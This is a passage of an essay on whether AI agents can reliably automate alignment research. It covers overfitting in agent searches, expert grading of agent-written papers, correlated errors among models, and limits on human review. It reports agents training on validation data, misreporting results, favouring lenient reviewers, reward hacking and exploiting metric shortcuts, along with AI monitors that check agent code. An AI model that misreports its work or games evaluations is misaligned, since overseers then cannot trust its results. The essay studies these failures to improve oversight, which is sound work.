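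Human researchers have this problem too. If a hundred teams each try ten variants, they make a thousand attempts, but they mostly publish the successes, so readers don't know how many failures to allow for. Agents' logs do record the failures, as Wen and colleagues point out, so a correction is possible. A single worthless variant has about a 5% chance of beating a precisely known baseline by 1.6 standard deviations or more. For the best of 100 such variants, the threshold with the same 5% chance is about 3.3 standard deviations.

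### Agents that saw only their scores did not overfit

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether long searches by agents inflate scores. They had Claude agents build models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, with up to several hundred attempts per task. After each attempt, the agent saw its score on validation data but not the data itself. Scores on a held-out set stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks. Agents did as well or slightly better when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

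The researchers attribute this to good strategies being short. They had a language model summarise the agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent, along with the training data. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had improved its score, the fresh agent came within 5% of that score or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

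The same idea gives a guarantee for agents that learn only whether they have improved. If M is the number of possible histories of feedback, n the number of validation examples and δ the accepted chance of error, the validation score should be within this margin of the true one:

margin = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

With 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, when only one history is possible. At the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, about 14 million histories are possible, but the margin is only about twice as large, at 4.7 points.

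Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise accuracy, whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. A checkpoint was flagged if a fresh agent working from a short summary could not reproduce its gains. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and only 6 of the other 64.

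This is good evidence that a long search need not overfit when the validation set is large and hidden from the agent. But the held-out set used the same metric as the validation set, so the experiment could not reveal a flaw in the metric. The advice "Make the SAE wider and sparser" fits easily into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent that followed it could get the same improvement on the sparsity-reconstruction curve and the same feature absorption.

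### What happened when the original authors graded the work

Bertran's agents had a score to guide them, but much research has none. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, and access to GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

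The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn conclusions from small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent was supposed to design a detector for when the data given to a prediction model no longer resemble its training data. After several signals from inside the model failed, the agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent made much the same mistake as someone who concludes that a model has lost some knowledge because a linear probe can't find it.

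The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts. One reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that others would fail. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment. Both agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewer and cited its verdict in their final reports.

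The study found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to raise a score without doing the intended task. David Africa, who graded the other paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact, but the logs showed no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Most collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected cherry-picking. More agents of this kind might therefore fill a field with weak negative results rather than inflated positive ones.

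Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a bias they disclose. When the researchers repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, although that agent found a more realistic dataset.

### Do copies of a model share blind spots?

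If several reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, asking all of them helps less than it seems to. For n equally accurate reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion is worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1. But the range for people comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

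*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Both studies used questions with known answers, so it is a guess that models would overlook the same missing control in an experiment.

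Shared errors are most dangerous when someone combines evidence from several papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but at least 10% if they all depend on one theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong.

Agents already tend to choose similar methods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those against power seeking trained it to prefer some answers over others. Teams that explored more widely did not score higher, so this convergence did not visibly hurt benchmark results, but it would matter if the whole approach were wrong. The monitors that checked the agents' code also ran on the agents' own model.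 Still, copies of a model can catch each other's mistakes. In the work that Kirgis and colleagues examined, helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which was instructed to check them, caught every case.

### More results than people can check

Suppose one study in ten has a serious error and reviewers can check 50 studies a month. If researchers produce 50 a month, reviewers check all five flawed ones. If agents produce 1,000 a month at the same error rate, about 95 of the 100 flawed ones go unchecked.

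Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors to be harder to spot. Rewarding a model for pleasing human judges removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

People's capacity to review this work is already limited. Kirgis's group studied only two papers, partly because grading took experts days. Chen's agents produced more methods than people could rerun, so an AI monitor checked that the agents' written descriptions matched their code. Wen and colleagues say that checking their agents' ideas still takes people far less time than inventing them would. But they expect that agents trained only to get good results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

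Unchecked errors can also spread. People currently design the metrics that agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues forecast that agents will later design their own, and that a flaw in one metric would affect all the research that used it. Flaws in metrics designed by people already spread this way, since papers have continued to use SAEBench scores that Chanin rejected in an audit.

Science usually corrects such errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the contradicting evidence might be a dangerous model that someone has already deployed. The argument is stronger for judging whether a superhuman system is safe than for work on probes, SAEs and unlearning, where researchers found the errors with harmless experiments such as control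 tasks and relearning tests.

### The control nobody has invented

Researchers published probe accuracies for years before Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. An agent trying to raise those accuracies in 2017 could have run thousands of experiments without learning how much its probes memorised.

A reader commenting on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* made a similar point about aviation. Aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Engineers were checking whether the automation met its specification, and human-factors researchers from outside had to introduce the idea of "mode confusion", in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. The commenter worried that automated research would lack the ability to question its own framing.

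Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which ones matter. He expects that AI won't be able to replace human judgement on this for at least 18 months from March 2026. The 2026 position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities.

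There is little evidence on whether agents can invent controls. Claude Opus 5 improvised a control for its supposed "cat" latent, but that is different from noticing that a whole field lacks a test.

### Cheaper checks, and who designs them

Agents could also make the known checks routine. Chen's study allowed each method half an hour of training, so running five seeds of a method and five of a control would take about five hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that agents could do a great deal to test and improve the methods used to evaluate research. He is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and most metrics for probes, SAEs and unlearning belong in that group.

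Agents can also attack a metric on purpose. Bertran's agents overfitted readily when told to, and Wen's found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. A team could ask agents to raise an explanation score or lower a WMDP score without improving the method, then fix the flaws they exploit before using the metric. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which one group of agents hides errors in research papers and people try to find them with help from other agents.

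Selecting agents by their scores does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own software over several generations, keeping the versions that scored higher. On a separate programming task, reward hacking became less common with each generation, although the researchers could not tell which changes were responsible.

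These checks help only if someone asks for them. In Chen's study, people chose the benchmarks, the held-out test and the limits on how much ability the model could lose. Wen and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without overfitting.

That seems right for problems with a measurable outcome, but evaluation design is also where research on probes, SAEs and unlearning went wrong. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and suggest a system that could generate a realistic one from a few examples. Such a system would save a lot of human work, but it would also bring us closer to the situation Bowkis and colleagues warn about, in which AI systems produce both the methods and the metrics used to judge them.
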